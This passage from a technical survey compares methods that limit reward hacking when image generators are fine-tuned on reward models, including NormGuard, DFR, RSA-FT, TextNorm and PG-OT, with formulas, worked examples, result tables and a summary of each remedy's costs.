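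Moving the reference is risky because many small permitted moves can add up to a large one. When He and colleagues continued GARDO to 1,400 steps on the text task, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03, declines that were small but still growing.

GARDO's selection rule seems well suited to surrogates. A developer who retrains a surrogate already has target scores for some of the new images, and could calculate U from the difference between an image's ranks on the surrogate and the target metric. This would remove the need for auxiliary reward models, a need that He and colleagues name as GARDO's main limitation.

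*NormGuard* (June 2026) targets a fault in the generator's velocity vectors rather than particular images. It found that these vectors were 5% to 15% longer after fine-tuning on PickScore. The finished latent is the starting noise plus all the movement during sampling. If every velocity grows by a small share δ, the latent's average squared size grows by about 2δ, so velocities that are 10% longer add about 20%. The decoded images have stronger contrast, harsher edges and unnatural colours.

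Shortening the velocities after training doesn't work. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore stayed almost the same, but the images became over-sharpened and unnaturally lit. The network had adapted to its longer velocities, so the correction has to take place during training. NormGuard adds the penalty

λ · max( 0, ( ‖v‖² − ‖v_orig‖² ) / ‖v_orig‖² )

The penalty is 0.21 · λ when the velocity is 10% longer than the original's, and zero when it is the same length or shorter. Unlike the KL penalty, it doesn't restrict the velocity's direction.

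The evaluation covered seven combinations of generator, training method and reward. Two vision-language models, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1, chose the images made with NormGuard more often than those made without it in all seven, and the reward hardly changed. In one run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore fell from 0.869 to 0.866 with NormGuard, while GPT-4.1 chose the NormGuard image 67% of the time and the image made without it 30%. A detector of generated images scored the NormGuard images as more realistic in six of the seven combinations.

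Stopping early didn't achieve the same effect. Without NormGuard, FLUX.2-klein-base had a realism score of 0.259 after 160 iterations and 0.240 after 200, while PickScore rose from 0.898 to 0.905. With NormGuard, realism was 0.274 and PickScore was 0.910 after 200 iterations. Adding NormGuard to a KL penalty also raised realism, from 0.256 to 0.329 at the strongest setting. The benefit was larger with fewer sampling steps. In comparisons judged by Qwen3.5, NormGuard's lead grew from 9 points at 28 steps to 20 points at 4, although the generator wasn't distilled for four-step sampling.

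A generator whose velocities have normal length can still make pictures unrelated to the prompt, or the same picture every time. NormGuard is therefore a narrow remedy for over-sharpening and exaggerated colour, and it works better alongside a KL penalty than in place of one.

### Preserving the set of images

The usual KL penalty compares how two generators make an image. It penalises a new route from noise to image even if the finished pictures are as varied as before. In October 2026, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, proposed DFR (distributional functional rewards), which compares the finished images directly. It adds a bonus to each image's advantage. The main version uses distances between latents:

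bonus(x) = average of ‖x − x′‖ᵇ − average of ‖x − y‖ᵇ

The first average is over the current generator's other images x′ for the same prompt, and the second is over images y from the original generator. The exponent b is between 0 and 2. The first term favours images that differ from the rest, and the second penalises images unlike those from the original generator.

Suppose each image is a single number, b is 1, and the original generator made images at 0, 2 and 4 for a prompt. The current generator has begun to collapse, and all its other images are at 3. A new image's bonus is then its distance from 3 minus its average distance from the three originals. Another image at 3 gets 0 − 1.67, or −1.67, while an image at 1 gets 2 − 1.67, or 0.33. An image at 10 would get the highest bonus of the three if only variety counted, but it is so far from the originals that it gets 7 − 8, or −1.

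The bonus comes from the derivative of the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two generators' distributions. If 𝓡(p) is this distance for a generator p, an image's bonus is minus the rate at which 𝓡 changes when p makes that image slightly more often. Any suitable measure of distance or variety gives a bonus in this way. A second version of DFR uses the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID. A third uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look to people, and rewards only variety.

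Passaro and colleagues added these bonuses to RAM, a fast training method that uses only the reward's values and already penalizes velocity changes. They compared the generators when each first reached a given target score, which makes it harder for a method to look safe just by learning slowly. The table shows the results at a score of 0.96. FID measures how far each generator's images are from the original generator's images for the same prompts, and the RAM row uses the penalty strength that gave the best results.

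| Training | FID, GenEval | Diversity, GenEval | FID, text | Diversity, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| RAM | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| RAM with the latent-distance bonus | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| RAM with the DreamSim bonus | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

Strengthening RAM's own penalty could not produce these results on GenEval. RAM reached 0.96 with all three random seeds at strength 2, but 0.95 at strength 3 and 0.94 at strength 4. The bonuses reduced the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Even with the DreamSim bonus, the GenEval run lost a quarter of the original's diversity.

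The bonuses make each training step 3% to 9% longer. The latent-distance version needs eight reference images per prompt but no image encoder. It took 7% longer than RAM at strength 3 to reach 0.95 on GenEval. Passaro and colleagues point out that DFR preserves the original model's biases along with its variety, and that developers have to tune the bonus and the velocity penalty together.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

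The limits so far leave the reward unchanged. RSA-FT, from March 2026, changes the point at which training takes its gradient. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, replace an image's score with the lowest score among its close neighbours:

R_flat(x) = min R(x + δ), over all changes δ shorter than ρ

They approximate the minimum with one step against the gradient:

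R_flat(x) ≈ R( x − ρ · ∇R / ‖∇R‖ )

For small ρ, the flattened score is roughly R(x) − ρ · ‖∇R‖, so images where the reward is steep lose more than images where it is flat. Suppose two images score 0.30 and 0.31, with gradients of length 1 and 4. With ρ = 0.01, their flattened scores are 0.29 and 0.27, which reverses their order. RSA-FT does the same with the generator's weights. It moves them a short distance in the direction that lowers the reward, generates an image there, and uses the gradient from that point to update the original weights.

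Kim and Sim tested the method with four reward-gradient methods. The table gives scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts. The training reward was HPSv2.1, whose scores are multiplied by 100 here. Before fine-tuning, the generator scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | PickScore | PickScore with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
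| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

RSA-FT also raised the scores of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and a 17-person study supported the result. Each kind of flattening alone helped DRaFT-LV, AlignProp and ReFL, and combining the two gave the highest HPSv2.1 score with each method.

But the training reward also rose, so part of the benefit may come from easier optimisation rather than less hacking. The gain was by far the largest for AlignProp, whose long gradient chains are unstable. PickScore is also closely related to HPSv2.1 and tends to rise with it. Kim and Sim did find that PickScore fell as the reward became sharper during a DRaFT run, with a correlation of −0.80. But both quantities change during training, so the correlation doesn't show that sharpness caused the decline.

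Flattening also doesn't necessarily keep the generator near the original. When Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to ReFL, the FID between the fine-tuned generator's images and the original's fell from 76.4 to 48.7, but when they added it to DRTune, the FID rose from 88.8 to 92.9. A reward can be wrong without being steep. If a text reader overrates every image with huge letters, a slightly changed image will score just as highly, so the lowest score nearby is no more accurate. The weight change also requires an extra backward pass, which roughly doubles the work per update.

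A wrong score can also reveal itself when the prompt changes. TextNorm, the method of Kim and colleagues, compares an image's score for its own prompt, c₀, with its scores for similar but incorrect prompts, c₁ to cₘ:

R_norm(x, c₀) = exp(R(x, c₀)/τ) / Σ exp(R(x, cⱼ)/τ)

The sum includes the correct prompt, and τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. One image scores 1.0 for four, 0.9 for three and 0.5 for five. Another scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same counts. With τ = 0.1, their normalised scores are 0.73 and 0.99, so the second image ranks higher despite its lower raw score for four.

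Simple rules can produce the incorrect prompts for counts, and a language model can write them for more complicated descriptions. Kim and colleagues tested the scores on 27,500 images that people had marked as matching the prompt or not. PickScore ranked a matching image above a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. Comparing with incorrect prompts from a language model raised this to 78.0%, while using random prompts lowered it to 64.1%. Adding ImageReward as a second model brought it to 82.2%. With both models, the reward is the average of their normalised scores minus a multiple of the variance, so disagreement between them lowers the reward.

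When Kim and colleagues trained on a selection of high-scoring images, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons for prompt alignment as it lost, and image quality was about the same or slightly better. With DDPO, alignment improved more, but image quality got worse. They suggest this happened because the annotators whose labels guided TextNorm's settings had judged mainly alignment. Another reason is that anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt, such as sharpness or good lighting, cancels out in TextNorm's formula, so TextNorm doesn't reward the generator for preserving it. A separate reward for quality, such as the artefact detector that Hong and colleagues added to their training rewards, could do so.

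A conservative surrogate instead subtracts a penalty where its training data are thin. BRAID, which Uehara, Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is for cases in which developers have a fixed set of scored examples and cannot obtain more. Its objective is

E[ R(x) − g(x) ] − α · KL( p ‖ q )

where g(x) is large for images about which the surrogate is uncertain. SEIKO, by the same group, has a plus sign in front of g. If one image has a predicted score of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and another has 0.7 and 0.05, BRAID prefers the second (0.65 against 0.60) and SEIKO the first (1.20 against 0.75). Unlike SEIKO, BRAID has no later round of queries to correct a mistake, so it gives up some good unfamiliar images to avoid bad ones. Its protection is only as good as g, and a neural network can be confidently wrong.

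Developers can also train a larger reward model, as Wu et al. did for RewardDance. He et al. object that scaling does not remove errors on images outside the training data, and even the largest RewardDance model misranked about a fifth of the unfamiliar pairs. A larger model therefore reduces the need for the other remedies but does not replace them. Developers also have to run it on every training image.

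### Several rewards with limits for each prompt

Reward-gradient methods often minimise the loss

L(x) = C − R(x)

where C is a constant meant to represent the highest possible reward. In May 2026, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argued that using one C for every prompt can lead to reward hacking. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest attainable scores differed considerably.

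The constant does not prevent this, because its derivative is zero, so C − R and −R produce the same update. If the best score an image can get for a prompt without exploiting the reward model's errors is 0.6, the loss still pushes an image at 0.6 upwards just as it pushes one at 0.2, and the score can rise further only by exploiting an error. Combining several rewards into a weighted sum changes the direction of the push but adds no stopping point. A squared loss, (C − R)², does stop at C, but that helps only if C is attainable for the prompt. LaSRO's single cap on high scores has a similar weakness.

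Ba and colleagues' method, PG-OT, sets targets for each prompt. Before training, the original generator makes 50 images per prompt, and several reward models score them. The images that no other image matches or beats on every reward form the Pareto frontier. PG-OT then uses optimal transport to pair the scores of newly generated images with those on the frontier, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. Training moves each new image's scores towards the frontier scores they are paired with.

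The method starts with four rewards. Two of them, ICT and HP, predicted human choices with about 88% accuracy, compared with 73% for HPSv2 and 60% for CLIP. At intervals, GPT-4o checks for early signs of reward hacking. If a weak reward shows them, GPT-4o removes it and returns training to an earlier version of the model. Once only the strong rewards remain, the targets come from new images that score higher than the current one on every reward, so the targets can keep improving.

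Ba and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, a fast distilled generator, by backpropagating through its last two steps. The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned model's images that scored better or worse than the original's on several rewards at once.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
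| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
| Separate target for each reward and prompt, no transport | 28.3 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| PG-OT | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

In comparisons by ten annotators, PG-OT won 76% of the time against the original generator and 61% against training on HP alone. Preparing the frontiers took two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each iteration then took 3% longer.

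The version in the table's third row had a target for each prompt, yet it did worse than the weighted sum, which had none. This is a problem for Ba and colleagues' explanation. Attainable targets alone weren't enough, so much of PG-OT's advantage must come from the transport step, the removal of weak rewards or the advancing frontier. PG-OT also did less well on some of the weaker scores. It beat the original on HPSv2 for 62% of images, compared with 88% after training on HPSv2 alone, and on CLIP's score for only 44%.

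### What each remedy gives up, and where it has worked

The table separates remedies tested with reward gradients from those tested only with reward values. The second group includes policy gradients and methods such as RAM that train with the denoising loss on weighted images. The table omits BRAID and larger reward models because they change how developers train the surrogate, not how the generator uses it.

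| Remedy | Tested with reward gradients? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Slower progress, and a new search for λ for each generator |
| Scaling the adapter | Yes | Some of the reward |
| Annealed guidance | Yes | A second network run at mixed steps |
| GARDO | No | Two auxiliary reward models |
| DFR | No | 3% to 9% more time per step, and reference images |
| NormGuard | No | A comparison with the original's velocity |
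| RSA-FT | Yes | Roughly twice the work per update |
| TextNorm | No | Several scores per image, and image quality under DDPO |
| PG-OT | Yes | Frontiers for every prompt, and lower CLIP scores |

GARDO may transfer poorly to reward gradients because its penalty depends on an image's score. If the surrogate ranks an image correctly but has the wrong gradient there, U will be low and GARDO will apply no penalty. DFR is difficult to use in practice because it estimates variety from a group of images for one prompt, and Clark and colleagues' DRaFT runs on the aesthetic score used batches of only four images. The latent-distance bonus is differentiable, though, so a reward-gradient method could follow its gradient directly.

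NormGuard is easier to apply to other methods because its penalty needs only the two generators' velocities at the same noisy latent. *NormGuard* leaves Flow-GRPO out of its tests because that method's gradient comes from the probabilities of whole sampling steps. ReFL and DRTune also change the velocity through a different mechanism from the methods in the paper, so a test is still needed to show that their velocities grow in the same way.

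TextNorm's normalised score has a gradient if the original reward does, but the gradient is close to zero once the score approaches 1. That would protect images that already clearly match their prompts from further changes. It could also stop training too early if the incorrect prompts are too easy to tell from the correct one.

There is even less evidence for two-step generators. The closest experiment is PG-OT's, which combined reward gradients with a fast generator but used existing reward models rather than a surrogate trained on a target metric. LaSRO relies on its distillation loss as an anchor, but Jia and colleagues did not compare this anchor with the remedies above. NormGuard would be easy to add and worth trying first, because its benefit grew as the number of sampling steps fell.
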